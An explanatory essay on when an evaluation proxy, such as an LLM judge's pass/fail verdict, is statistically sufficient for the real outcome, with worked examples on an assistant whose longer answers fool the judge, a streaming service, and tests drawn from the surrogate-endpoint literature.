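# Testing whether an evaluation proxy is sufficient for the outcome it stands in for

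## What it means for a proxy to be sufficient

An evaluation proxy is a cheap or early measurement that an evaluator uses in place of an outcome that is expensive, slow or impossible to observe. Medical researchers and economists call it a surrogate. Oncologists measure tumours long before they can count deaths. Economists judge a job-training programme by its first year or two of employment records, although they want to know its effect over a much longer part of people's working lives. Companies that build AI assistants use a second language model, called a judge, to score the assistant's answers, because finding out whether each answer helped its user takes time and money.

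A proxy is sufficient when, once its value is known, knowing which drug, programme or software version produced the case does not help predict the outcome. This is a much stronger property than correlation, because a proxy can track the outcome well among the cases an evaluator has studied and still rank two treatments in the wrong order. Statisticians have studied the difference since the 1980s, mostly for clinical trials, and since 2025 researchers have been applying the statisticians' definitions to the evaluation of AI systems.

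S is the proxy, and Y is the target outcome. T is the arm, meaning which of the competing versions or treatments produced the case. X stands for background facts that the arm cannot influence, such as the user's language or the topic of the question. A label is an observed value of Y for a single case. An evaluator can use labelled cases to learn the calibration function f(S, X), which gives the average outcome for each combination of S and X, and then use it to predict outcomes where labels are missing. The residual, Y − f(S, X), is the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes.

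### An assistant and its judge

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. A judge marks each answer pass or fail, and that verdict is S. Y is 1 if the answer solved the customer's problem and 0 otherwise. The arms are the current version of the assistant and a new one. X is empty for now.

The judge passes 60% of the old version's answers. The company followed up with users of that version and found that 80% of the passed answers and 30% of the failed ones solve the problem, so f(pass) = 0.80 and f(fail) = 0.30. The old version therefore solves 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 60% of problems. The judge passes 70% of the new version's answers. The company has not yet followed up with the new version's users, so it applies the old version's calibration function and predicts a solve rate of 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 65%, a gain of five percentage points.

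But the new version passes more often because its answers are longer. The judge favours long answers, but users find them less useful, so only 65% of the passed answers now solve the problem. The rate for failed answers is still 30%. The overall rate of solved problems is therefore 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 54.5%, which is 5.5 points lower than with the old version.

| Per 1,000 questions | Old version | New version |
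|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass | 600 | 700 |
| Passed answers that solve the problem | 480 (80%) | 455 (65%) |
| Answers that fail | 400 | 300 |
| Failed answers that solve the problem | 120 (30%) | 90 (30%) |
| Problems solved, predicted from verdicts | 600 | 650 |
| Problems solved, in fact | 600 | 545 |

The loss of 55 solutions means that the longer answers hurt some users, for instance by burying the fix far down the page. If the new version had only padded 100 failing answers until the judge passed them, the same 600 users would still have got a solution, and the only harm would have been a false report of progress.

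The usual check on a judge, which compares its verdicts with outcomes, would not reveal this flaw. Under the old version, the share of solved problems is 50 points higher among passed answers than among failed ones, and the correlation between verdict and outcome is 0.50. Under the new version, the gap is 35 points and the correlation is 0.32, which is weaker but still clearly positive. Yet from the old version to the new one, the pass rate rises while the overall share of solved problems falls.

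In what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the proxy and the proxy rises with the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug that suppressed irregular heart rhythms but raised the risk of cardiac death. Showing that the proxy causes the outcome does not rule out the paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox in terms of average causal effects, and under that definition it can occur even when raising the proxy raises the outcome on average.

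*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues in 2024, that together rule the paradox out. First, higher proxy values must go with better outcomes within each arm. Second, the treatment must not shift the proxy downwards anywhere in its range. Third, treated cases must do at least as well as untreated ones at any proxy value. The assistant meets the first condition, since 80% and 65% both exceed 30%, and the second, since 70% exceeds 60%. It fails the third because a pass used to mean an 80% chance of a solution and now means a 65% chance.

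An evaluator might anticipate this by asking a set of questions that *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* takes from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. One is whether the treatment could harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy, as long answers do when they tire the reader. Another is whether the proxy and the outcome go together only because of a common cause. For example, answers to easy questions tend to pass, and people who ask easy questions tend to solve their problems whatever the assistant writes. VanderWeele also asks whether the treatment moves the proxy for one group of people while the proxy matters for another. The new version might gain passes among users who would have managed anyway and lose them among users who depended on a good answer. These are matters of judgement, and answering "probably not" to each raises confidence in the proxy but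 doesn't prove that it is sufficient.

Averages can also hide harm to individuals. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Chen and colleagues derived the original criteria for the paradox in 2007, and Ma and colleagues derived bounds in 2021 on the proportion of individuals who can have a worse outcome despite a favourable proxy.

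### Full sufficiency, mean sufficiency and mean transport

Full sufficiency requires the outcome to be statistically independent of the arm, given the proxy and the background facts:

$$Y \perp T \mid S, X$$

Most of the literature calls sufficiency the Prentice condition, after the biostatistician Ross Prentice. When Prentice wrote *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), his colleagues called a measurement a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the endpoint they cared about. Surrogates were attractive because a trial that counts a frequent or early event can be smaller and shorter than one that waits for deaths. Prentice defined a surrogate more strictly, as a variable for which a test of "no difference between treatments" is also "a valid test of the corresponding null hypothesis" for the true endpoint.

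Independence of outcome and arm, given the surrogate, is the operational form of that definition. Leaving X aside, the average outcome in arm t is

$$E[Y \mid T=t] = \sum_s E[Y \mid S=s, T=t]\; P(S=s \mid T=t).$$

Under full sufficiency the arm drops out of the first factor, so it can influence the outcome only by changing how often each proxy value occurs. If both versions of the assistant passed at the same rate, they would solve the same share of problems. To infer a difference in the outcome from a difference in the proxy, the proxy must also carry some information about the outcome, and the effects of its shifts must not cancel out. With a pass-or-fail proxy they cannot cancel, and the effect on the outcome is (0.80 − 0.30) × (0.70 − 0.60), or five percentage points. The company predicted this gain, and would have been right if a pass had meant the same thing for both versions.

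A surrogate that meets the definition provides only a valid yes-or-no test, and only for particular treatments. Prentice observed that blood pressure might be useful for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but useless for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. On one reading of the criterion, the surrogate must have exactly the same relationship to the outcome under every treatment compared, and Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" that many surrogates would.

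Mean sufficiency relaxes the condition from the whole distribution to the average:

$$E[Y \mid S, X, T] = E[Y \mid S, X]$$

Full sufficiency implies mean sufficiency, because identical distributions have identical averages. Mean sufficiency doesn't guarantee full sufficiency when the outcome can take more than two values. Suppose Y is a satisfaction rating from 0 to 10, and every passed answer from the old version earns a 5, while half of the new version's passed answers earn a 0 and the other half a 10. Passed answers average 5 in both versions, but no rating appears in both. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the problem got solved, the average determines the whole distribution, so the two conditions are equivalent. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that mean sufficiency is enough for an evaluator who wants only the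 average effect of a treatment.

Mean transport is weaker again and concerns one arm at a time. It holds for arm t when that arm's residuals average zero:

$$E_t[\,Y - f(S,X)\,] = 0$$

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) make this their basic requirement for a judge in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, because the mean residual equals the error in the calibrated estimate. In the new version of the assistant, the residuals average −0.15 over the 70% of answers that pass and zero over the rest. The overall mean is therefore −10.5 percentage points, which is the full difference between the predicted 65% and the true 54.5%.

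Mean sufficiency implies mean transport, provided the calibration function f comes from cases that behave like the new ones and covers every proxy value the new arm produces. If the average outcome at each proxy value is the same in every arm, f is right at each value, so its average prediction is right too. The converse fails because errors at different values can offset each other. Suppose a different new version also passes 70% of the time, but its passed answers solve 74% of problems and its failed answers solve 44%. Its overall rate is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 65%, as predicted, even though f is wrong about both passes and failures. The errors need not cancel at a different pass rate. Among customers whose questions get a pass 40% of the time, f predicts that 50% of problems are solved, but the true rate is 56%.

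(Terminology varies. Landesberg and Narayan use "mean sufficiency" for a more demanding condition, under which neither the question nor the full text of the answer improves the prediction once the score is known. A bare pass or fail has little hope of meeting that.)

Whether a proxy is sufficient depends on which measurements the evaluator includes in it. Suppose short passed answers solve 85% of problems and long ones 55%, whichever version wrote them. Suppose also that one-sixth of the old version's passed answers are long, compared with two-thirds of the new version's. Those shares reproduce the 80% for the old version and the 65% for the new one. The verdict is then sufficient only when combined with length, and a company that had recorded length would have predicted 54.5% from the start. Length belongs in S here rather than X because the arm changes it. Landesberg and Narayan found a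 similar benefit on real prompts. Adding answer length to the calibration raised the share of system pairs that their method ordered correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, make the general case for combining several proxies, and one of their examples is similar to the assistant. Clicks on informative advertisements are correlated with purchases, but a clickbait advertisement raises clicks without raising interest in the product. Clicks alone are therefore misleading, and adding the time people spend on the website will probably reduce the error. They also point out that a proxy is not fully sufficient if a hidden cause affects both it and the outcome, even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy. If the judge passes more of a new version's answers to hard questions, that version's passed answers will include more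 hard questions, and knowing the version will help predict the outcome unless X includes difficulty.

### Comparability and trial-level surrogacy

Sufficiency requires the relation between proxy and outcome to be the same across arms. An evaluator who learns a calibration function from labelled data and applies it to data with only the proxy also needs comparability. Comparability requires that relation to be the same in both datasets, and the labelled data to include all the values of S and X that occur in the proxy-only data. Athey and colleagues state it as a separate assumption and remark that earlier work on surrogates had mostly left it implicit.

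Either requirement can fail without the other. Suppose the company collected its labels in spring, and by autumn customers bring harder problems, so that passed answers solve 70% and failed answers 20% for both versions. The verdict is sufficient within the autumn data, but comparability has failed. The calibration function therefore overstates both versions by ten percentage points, giving 60% and 65% when the true rates are 50% and 55%. The estimated five-point difference between the versions is still correct, because the error happens to be the same at both verdicts.

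For the opposite case, go back to the version with the long answers and suppose the company draws its labels at random from an even mix of both versions. The labelled data now match the experiment perfectly. Passed answers in the mix solve 71.9% of problems, the calibration function adjusts, and the predicted gain shrinks from 5 points to 4.2. It is still a gain, and the truth is still a loss of 5.5. Of the original error of 10.5 points, then, 0.8 came from labels that covered only the old version and 9.7 from a proxy that is not sufficient. Athey and colleagues give a formula for each part. The one for insufficiency, without background facts, is

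$$E\left[\{\mu(S,1)-\mu(S,0)\}\;\frac{\rho(S)\,(1-\rho(S))}{\rho\,(1-\rho)}\right],$$

where μ(S, 1) and μ(S, 0) are the average outcomes under the new and the old arm at a given proxy value, ρ(S) is the share of cases at that value that belong to the new arm, and ρ is the new arm's share overall. For the assistant only passes contribute. They make up 65% of cases, the gap is −0.15, and the new version supplies 53.8% of them, so the bias is 0.65 × (−0.15) × (0.538 × 0.462 / 0.25), or −9.7 points. The formula for the comparability part shrinks as the treatment's effect on the proxy shrinks. A bad calibration does little harm to a comparison in which the proxy barely moves.

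Trial-level surrogacy compares effects across experiments instead of cases. Each past change to the assistant has one effect on the pass rate and one on the share of problems solved. Trial-level surrogacy holds to the extent that, across many such changes, the effects on the proxy predict the effects on the outcome. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, takes the idea from meta-analyses of clinical trials, treating each product change as a trial, and proves that trial-level surrogacy neither implies full sufficiency nor follows from it. For example, if every past gain in the pass rate had come from padding and had lowered the share of problems solved, the pass rate would still be an excellent predictor, but a gain in it would predict a loss in problems solved.

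### Which decision needs which condition

Ranking two versions requires the least from a proxy. The true difference between them is the predicted difference plus the difference between their mean residuals, so an error common to both cancels, and a small difference between their errors doesn't change the ranking. The company predicted a gain of five points. The new version would have been better as long as its mean residual stayed above −5 points, which means more than 72.9% of its passed answers had to solve the problem. At 65%, the old version would have been better. Landesberg and Narayan tested a deliberately unhelpful system whose calibrated score was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was still correctly ranked last.

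That system's ranking was right, but its level was badly wrong. Stating a level, such as "the assistant solves 65% of problems", requires mean transport for the version in question, as does a rule that releases a version once it clears a fixed bar. Claims about particular groups of users require more, because residuals that cancel overall may not cancel within each group. Mean sufficiency with comparability is enough for claims about averages in any group that can be identified from X. Claims about anything other than an average, such as the share of users who give the lowest rating, require full sufficiency.

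Mean transport is a fact about one arm, and an evaluator can learn it directly only by collecting labels in that arm. Without those labels, the evaluator has to infer it from more general assumptions, which in practice are the stronger conditions of mean sufficiency and comparability.

Approving a future change without measuring its outcome is a decision about something that does not exist yet. Schultzberg writes the risk as the probability that the true effect on the outcome is zero or negative, given the measured change d in the proxy and the class C of changes to which the new one belongs:

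$$P(\tau_Y \le 0 \mid d, C)$$

One earlier launch is not enough to estimate this number, because a single pair of effects cannot show whether the relationship is stable or particular to that launch. A collection of launches can be enough, assuming the next change comes from the same population as the earlier ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper. If the company's past changes all improved how the assistant looks up facts, they are poor evidence about a change that makes answers longer.

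### How a judge score came to count as a surrogate

According to Schultzberg, the standard way to validate a judge has long been to check whether it agrees with people about individual outputs, or whether a benchmark ranks whole models in the same order as people do. Neither check relates a change in the score to a change in what users experience.

Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index, which combines several short-term outcomes into one prediction of a long-term outcome, for problems such as job training. In 2025 Landesberg and Narayan applied it to judges, with the judge's score as S and an expensive assessment as Y, and proposed testing mean transport separately for each system with a small number of labels. They state that a judge's score is an unusual surrogate. A shrinking tumour may be part of how a drug prolongs life, but a score that the user never sees does not help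 solve the user's problem. The score and the outcome are parallel measurements of the same answer. A judge can therefore be sufficient only if its score registers every difference between versions' answers that matters to users, and length is a well-known example of a feature that judges register wrongly.

In 2026 Persson and colleagues applied the same theory to language models that stand in for human participants in an experiment. They show that full sufficiency and comparability are together enough to recover the average effect on people. This is a weaker requirement than the model's responses having the same distribution as people's, since the calibration function absorbs differences of scale and level. They also point out that a language model can respond differently each time it gets the same input, so a single response may not carry all the information about the treatment that the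 model's average response would. Blood pressure readings have this problem in a milder form. Averaging several responses helps if the average captures the treatment's effect. The same applies to a judge whose verdict on an answer changes from one run to the next.

Schultzberg, a co-author of that paper, moved to the trial level later the same year, partly for a practical reason. In ordinary offline evaluation, the judge scores answers to a fixed set of test questions, while the product's success rate comes from live users who ask their own questions. No single case then has both an S and a Y, so nobody can check full sufficiency directly. The imaginary company can check it only because it followed up the same users whose answers its judge had scored.

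## What must be true of the data if the proxy is sufficient

Sufficiency concerns probabilities that nobody observes, so an evaluator can test it only by checking what it implies about the data. The implications they can check depend on which quantities were recorded for the same cases. The most complete data include the arm, proxy, background facts and outcome for every case. Often the evaluator has only totals for each arm, such as the pass rate and the share of problems solved, and can't match individual verdicts to outcomes.

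### Outcomes paired with proxy values

Suppose the company has followed up 1,000 users of each version and knows the verdict on every answer they received. If the verdict is sufficient, passed answers must solve the same share of problems in both versions, and so must failed answers. But passed answers solve 80% of problems in one version and 65% in the other. That gap is about six standard errors, so a table of counts is enough to refute sufficiency. When the outcome is a rating, full sufficiency also requires the share of cases at each rating to match.

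A table of counts stops working when S and X take so many values that few cases share the same ones. The evaluator can then use residuals. Under mean sufficiency the residuals average zero in every arm at every value of S and X, so they still average zero after multiplication by any function g of the three:

$$E[\,(Y - f(S,X))\; g(S,X,T)\,] = 0$$

Each choice of g gives a different test. If g is 1 in arm t and 0 elsewhere, the equation requires the residuals in arm t to average zero, which Persson and colleagues propose as a falsification test. If g is 1 only for passed answers in arm t, the equation becomes a comparison within one verdict.

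Setting g to 1 for every case does not test sufficiency. The calibration function f is the average outcome at each value of S and X in the labelled data, so its average over those data equals the average of Y, however the arms differ. Some fitting methods make the two averages exactly equal in the sample. Landesberg and Narayan, for example, use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never falls as the score rises. Its predictions always have the same mean as the labels it was fitted to. Agreement between the predicted and actual averages on the pooled labels is therefore not evidence that the proxy is sufficient.

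With the even mix of labels described earlier, the old version's residuals average +4.8 points, the new version's average −4.8, and the pooled mean is zero. Two arms of equal size always have opposite mean residuals, so testing both adds nothing to testing one. The gap between the two means is 9.7 points, which matches the bias from insufficiency calculated earlier with the formula of Athey and colleagues. The gap and the bias agree in general because, at each proxy value, the new arm's average outcome equals f plus (1 − ρ(S)) times the difference between the arms (new minus old), and the old arm's equals f minus ρ(S) times that difference. If the company instead learns f from the old version alone, that version's mean residual is zero by construction, and only the new version's can provide a test.

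A mean residual can also differ from zero because f has the wrong shape. Suppose a judge gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and answers with those scores solve the problem 20%, 70% and 80% of the time, whichever version wrote them, so the score is sufficient. The best straight line through those rates predicts 27%, 57% and 87%, so a version whose answers mostly score 2 will have a mean residual of up to 13 points. Persson and colleagues say that a rejection refutes sufficiency only if the fitted function has recovered the true averages. This problem cannot arise with a pass-or-fail proxy and no background facts, because f is then just two averages.

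Equivalently, the arm must add nothing to a prediction of the outcome from S and X. In a regression of the outcome on the verdict and the version, the coefficient on the version should be zero. For the assistant it is −9.8 points. The regression should also let the version's effect differ between passed and failed answers, because errors in the two groups can cancel. They do so for the version described earlier, which has success rates of 74% for passed answers and 44% for failed ones. Its coefficient in the simple regression is about +0.9 points, which few companies would notice. Landesberg and Narayan suggest guarding against this by averaging residuals within each tenth of the score range as well as overall.

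An evaluator with several proxies can reduce them to a single number, the surrogate score of Athey and colleagues, which is the probability that a case belongs to the new arm given its S and X. They prove that if a set of proxies is sufficient, the outcome is independent of the arm among cases with the same surrogate score. If a judge issues ten ratings, for example, the evaluator can estimate one score per case and compare outcomes between arms among cases with similar scores. A difference refutes sufficiency. Finding no difference is weaker evidence for sufficiency than finding none at each combination of ratings, because cases with quite different ratings can have the same score.

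All these tests compare outcomes among answers with the same verdict. Measuring a judge's accuracy involves comparing verdicts among answers with the same outcome, which does not test sufficiency. Schultzberg proves that if a judge's error rates are the same in both arms, its errors shrink every true difference by a constant factor. Such a judge is generally not sufficient. On the old version, the company's judge passes 80% of the answers that solve the problem and 30% of those that do not. Suppose it has the same pass rates on another new version, which truly solves 70% of problems. It will pass 65% of that version's answers. Of the passed answers, 86% will solve the problem, up from 80% on the old version, and of the failed answers, 40% will, up from 30%. The old calibration function predicts a solve rate of 62.5%, so a true gain of ten points appears as 2.5.

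### Totals for each arm

Without paired labels, the evaluator can still use the fact that a sufficient proxy has a single calibration function. Write p_t(s) for the share of cases in arm t with proxy value s, and y_t for the arm's average outcome. Leaving X aside, mean sufficiency implies

$$y_t = \sum_s f(s)\, p_t(s) \quad \text{for every arm } t.$$

Each arm's average outcome is a weighted average of the same numbers f(s), with different weights in each arm. For a yes-or-no outcome, every f(s) lies between 0 and 1. The evaluator knows the weights and the average outcomes, so they can check whether any such f would produce those averages.

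Subtracting one arm from another gives

$$y_1 - y_0 = \sum_s f(s)\,[\,p_1(s) - p_0(s)\,].$$

Some proxy values are more common in the new arm and others less common. The gains add up to some amount V, and the losses add up to the same amount. This V is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The outcome would change most if every gained case had the highest value of f and every lost case the lowest, so

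$$|y_1 - y_0| \le (\max f - \min f)\,V \le V.$$

Outcomes therefore cannot differ between arms by more than the proxy's distribution does. Under full sufficiency, the same limit applies to the share of cases with any particular outcome, such as the lowest rating. Persson and colleagues use this inequality for a different purpose, to bound the error when the human and simulated data cover different proxy values.

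The assistant's pass rate rises from 60% to 70%, so V is ten points. If the share of solved problems had fallen by 15 points, from 60% to 45%, the company could have refuted sufficiency without any paired label. The two equations would then require passed answers to solve none of the problems and failed answers to solve 150% of them, which is impossible.

The actual fall of 5.5 points is within the limit. Both totals exactly match a calibration function in which 38% of passed answers and 93% of failed answers solve the problem (0.6 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.93 = 60%, and 0.7 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.93 = 54.5%). A judge with this calibration would mostly pass bad answers. The company cannot rule out such a judge from the totals alone, but it can by assuming that a passed answer is at least as likely to solve the problem as a failed one. Under that assumption, a rise in the pass rate cannot lower the share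 of solved problems, so any fall refutes sufficiency.

Limits on f also help, because every arm's average must lie within them. Suppose the company is confident that at least 30% of customers solve their problem even after a useless answer, and at least 20% will not solve it whatever the answer. If these limits hold for both passed and failed answers, f lies between 0.30 and 0.80. No version can then solve fewer than 30% or more than 80% of problems, and two versions with pass rates ten points apart can differ by at most five points in problems solved. The fall of 5.5 points would be just enough to refute sufficiency, but the company would need very precise totals to rely on such a small margin.

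The limit V is also looser than it needs to be, because it ignores the level of the outcome. The old version's 60% restricts f too, so the new version's share of solved problems could not fall by more than 6.7 points. A larger fall would require failed answers to solve more than 100% of problems. A fall of eight points would therefore satisfy the inequality but be impossible under any single f.

More arms make the test stronger. With a pass-or-fail proxy, the equation for each arm is a straight line in its pass rate:

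$$y_t = f(\text{fail}) + [\,f(\text{pass}) - f(\text{fail})\,]\; p_t(\text{pass})$$

If the verdict is sufficient, all versions lie on one line when solve rate is plotted against pass rate. The first two versions have pass rates of 60% and 70% and solve 60% and 54.5% of problems, so a third version with a pass rate of 80% should solve 49%. If it solves 65%, no calibration function f fits all three. The second and third versions already break the two-arm limit in that case, because their solve rates differ by 10.5 points and their pass rates by only 10. If the third version solved 60% instead, every pair of versions would be possible, but the three together would still be impossible. We can't tell from this failure which version differs from the others. The first and third might share a calibration function that the second departs from, or the first two might share one that the third departs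 from.

For a proxy with more values, linear programming does the same job. A linear programme finds the best value of a quantity subject to linear constraints, and the evaluator can use one to look for the f that comes closest to every total:

$$\min_{f,\,e}\; e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big|\,y_t - \sum_s f(s)\,p_t(s)\Big| \le e \;\text{ for every } t, \quad 0 \le f(s) \le 1$$

We can also require f to rise with the score. If the smallest possible e is zero, some calibration function fits all the arms. For the three versions at 60%, 54.5% and 65%, the smallest e is four percentage points, reached when f is 66% for passes and 41% for failures. With 1,000 follow-ups per version and accurately known pass rates, the middle version is about four standard errors from the line, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

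The totals reveal more when there are more arms relative to the number of proxy values. Each arm supplies one equation, and each proxy value adds one unknown. A verdict has two unknowns, so a third arm tests whether it is sufficient. A score from 1 to 10 has ten unknowns, so with only a few arms the evaluator must rely on the limits on f and on f's shape. In *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) consider a company with a long record of experiments. They look for a function of the proxies whose average equals the average outcome in every experiment, and note that there is generally more than one such function when the proxies are continuous.

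Bibaut and colleagues also correct for a bias that matters when each experiment is small. The natural measure of misfit, the squared gap between an arm's actual and predicted averages, overstates the misfit because it includes sampling noise. They split each experiment's cases in half, compute the gap in each half and multiply the two gaps. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out of the product.

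A test on totals can fail for reasons other than an insufficient proxy. The proxy shares and the outcomes have to describe the same population. If the judge scores a fixed set of test questions and the outcomes come from live users, as in the setting that Schultzberg describes, the totals may not fit simply because users ask different questions. If the verdict is sufficient only when the question's difficulty is known, the company has to tabulate verdicts by difficulty for each version, or run the test separately for easy and hard questions. Grouping scores into bins can also make the test fail, because losing detail can make a sufficient score insufficient.

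Even one average outcome per arm can make sufficiency and comparability jointly testable. Athey and colleagues consider an evaluator who has the arm and the proxy in one dataset and the proxy and the outcome in another. They prove that sufficiency, comparability and random assignment then have no testable consequences, except that the two datasets must cover the same values of S and X. This is because the experiment's missing outcomes can be filled in by drawing from the other dataset at the same S and X. The completed data satisfy all the assumptions and agree with everything the evaluator has seen. But suppose the company knows f from old labels and then learns that the new version solves 54.5% of problems, not the predicted 65%. The discrepancy refutes sufficiency and comparability taken together, although it doesn't show which of them failed.

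### Sufficiency and mediation

Papers on surrogates often describe sufficiency as a fact about causes. Persson and colleagues, for instance, explain the Prentice condition by saying that the proxy "fully mediates" the effect of the treatment. Full mediation means that the arm changes the outcome only by changing the proxy. Let Y(t, s) be the outcome that a case would have if its arm were t and its proxy value were set to s. Full mediation requires

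$$Y(0, s) = Y(1, s) \quad \text{for every case and every } s.$$

Sufficiency is a claim about prediction, so a proxy can be sufficient without mediating the effect on the outcome. For example, a judge's verdict can be sufficient even though it mediates nothing, because users never see it.

Mediation can also hold without sufficiency. Bibaut and colleagues give the example of a streaming service where people with more free time both watch more and are more likely to keep their subscriptions. Suppose half the users have free time and half are busy, and the service cannot tell which is which. Users with free time renew 80% of the time if they watch something in their first week. Busy users renew 50% of the time if they watch and 40% if they don't. Under the old version of the service, all the users with free time watch and none of the busy ones do. The new version persuades half of the busy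 users to watch, and it affects renewals in no other way.

| Per 1,000 users | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who watch | 500 | 750 |
| Watchers who renew | 400 (80%) | 525 (70%) |
| Users who do not watch | 500 | 250 |
| Non-watchers who renew | 200 (40%) | 100 (40%) |
| All users who renew | 600 | 625 |

Watching fully mediates the effect, but the renewal rate among watchers falls from 80% to 70% because the new watchers are busy people. The old calibration function predicts 700 renewals under the new version, a gain of 100, but the true gain is 25.

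A regression of renewal on watching and version would give the new version a negative coefficient. This correctly shows that watching is not sufficient for renewal, so the service should not trust its forecast. But the coefficient is not a valid test of mediation, because it wrongly suggests that the new version drives watchers away when it has harmed nobody. The coefficient is negative because the regression holds watching fixed, and different people watch under the two versions. Watching is a collider, a variable affected by two causes, which here are the version and free time. Looking only at cases with the same value of a collider makes its causes correlated even if they were independent.

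In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) warn against this regression for the same reason. They used subscribers' first months of reading and payments to predict long-term revenue at *The Boston Globe*, and describe the surrogacy assumption as comparable to assuming that a treatment works only through the surrogates. Athey and colleagues call surrogacy testable whenever all the variables are available for the same cases. The two statements are compatible because they concern different hypotheses. Regression can refute the independence of outcome and arm given the proxy, but it cannot by itself show whether a direct effect or a hidden common cause makes them dependent. An evaluator who only wants to predict outcomes needs the independence, while a researcher who wants to know how a treatment works needs a test of mediation.

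### A test of full mediation

*Testing Mechanisms* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) presents a test that remains valid when hidden causes affect both the proxy and the outcome. The test requires random assignment to the arms and, in its simplest form, an assumption that the treatment moves the proxy in only one direction. For a pass-or-fail proxy, this assumption means that each case would pass in both arms, fail in both, or pass only in the new arm.

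Under full mediation, the arm cannot change the outcome of a case whose proxy value would be the same in both arms. Every case that passes in the old arm would also pass in the new one with the same outcome. The cases that pass only in the new arm can add to the number of passes with any given outcome but cannot reduce it. For any set A of outcomes, then,

$$P(Y \in A, S=\text{pass} \mid T=1) \;\ge\; P(Y \in A, S=\text{pass} \mid T=0),$$

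and by the same reasoning the share of cases that fail and have an outcome in A cannot be higher in the new arm. Econometricians already used these inequalities to test instrumental variables, which are sources of random variation that affect an outcome only through one particular cause. Kwon and Roth's starting point is that full mediation makes the treatment an instrument of exactly this kind.

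Kwon and Roth's main example is an experiment in Saudi Arabia by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020). Most of the men underestimated how many other men accept women working outside the home, and the experimenters told a randomly chosen group the true figure. All the men then chose between signing their wives up for a job-search service and taking a gift card. The information raised both sign-ups and the number of wives who applied for jobs in the following months. If it affected applications only through sign-ups, the share of women who applied for a job without having been signed up could not be higher in the informed group. That share was higher, and the difference was significant at the 5% level. Kwon and Roth estimate that, among women whose husbands would not have signed them up with or without the information, it changed whether at least 11% applied for a job.

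The streaming service satisfies all the inequalities, as it should. Watchers who renew increase from 400 to 525, watchers who leave increase from 100 to 225, and both groups of non-watchers shrink. The assistant does not satisfy them. If the proxy is sufficient and the new version never loses a pass that the old one earned, the number of answers that pass and solve the problem cannot fall, but it drops from 480 to 455. So at least 25 of the 600 answers that pass under either version must no longer solve the problem under the new one.

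In the assistant example, full mediation allows success rates that sufficiency rules out. Under full mediation, the 100 extra passes could all be answers that solve nothing, which would lower the success rate of passed answers from 80% to 480/700, or 68.6%. A rate of 70% would therefore have refuted sufficiency but not mediation. The observed 65% refutes both, but the case against mediation assumes that no question lost its pass under the new version. If as few as 25 questions in 1,000 had lost their pass, 125 rather than 100 must have gained one, and full mediation could account for all the counts.

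Kwon and Roth extend the test to proxies with several values and to several proxies at once. In these cases the evaluator knows how many cases had each value before and after, but not how many moved from one value to another. The evaluator therefore uses a linear programme to search for a pattern of movement that fits these totals and meets one further condition. For every proxy value and every set of outcomes, the number of cases with that value and an outcome in that set must not grow by more than the number of cases that moved to that value. If no such pattern exists, the data refute full mediation. The evaluator can allow a chosen share of cases to move in the unexpected direction, or drop the restriction on direction. Kwon and Roth prove that these conditions use all the information in the data, so data that satisfy them could have come from a fully mediated process.

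The test has the most power when the proxy takes few values and the treatment moves it little. If every case could have changed its proxy value, there may be no case whose outcome should have stayed the same, in which case the test cannot reject. A noisy measurement of the true mediator also generally violates the conditions, even when the mediator itself satisfies them. Kwon and Roth show how to correct for noise of a known size if the noise is unrelated to the arm and the outcome once the true value is fixed. A judge that favours one version's long answers does not meet this requirement.

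In a second application, Kwon and Roth re-examined a trial by Baranov, Bhalotra, Biroli and Maselko (2020), in which therapy for new mothers improved the women's economic position. Baranov et al. had suggested that the therapy worked by bringing a grandmother into the home and by improving the relationship with the husband. The test rejected each explanation by itself but not the two together. Kwon and Roth suggest that their test could also help people who justify a surrogate by arguing that the treatment works only through it. A rejection removes that justification but does not refute sufficiency, because a proxy can be sufficient without mediating anything.

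### What a passed test leaves open

A proxy can pass all of these tests on the arms in the data and still fail on a new arm, because the new arm has its own calibration function and the old arms' data don't restrict it. Suppose the company has compared twenty versions and found that in each, passed answers solve 80% of problems and failed ones solve 30%. The twenty-first version is the first to write long answers. Its passed answers might solve 80% of problems or only 65%, and the earlier data would look the same either way. Persson and colleagues make the same point about their residual test, which can succeed on past treatments and fail on new ones.

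Continuous proxies bring a further difficulty, even for the arms in the data and with unlimited labels. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) considers tests of whether two variables are independent given a third. It proves that when the third variable is continuous, any test that rejects independence at most 5% of the time whenever independence holds also rejects it at most 5% of the time when independence fails, however it fails and whatever the sample size. The theorem covers the comparison of two arms with a yes-or-no outcome.

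Suppose a judge's scores run from 0 to 1 with unlimited decimals, and among answers scoring around 0.7, the old version's solve 80% of problems and the new version's solve 65%. In a second world, the twentieth decimal of the score is always odd for the old version and even for the new one, and the solve rate depends on that digit. The score is sufficient in the second world, since the version can be read from it. But someone who didn't know which digit to inspect couldn't tell a real dataset from the second world apart from one from the first. A test that must never wrongly reject sufficiency in worlds like the second, whichever digit holds the pattern, therefore can't reject it in the first world either.

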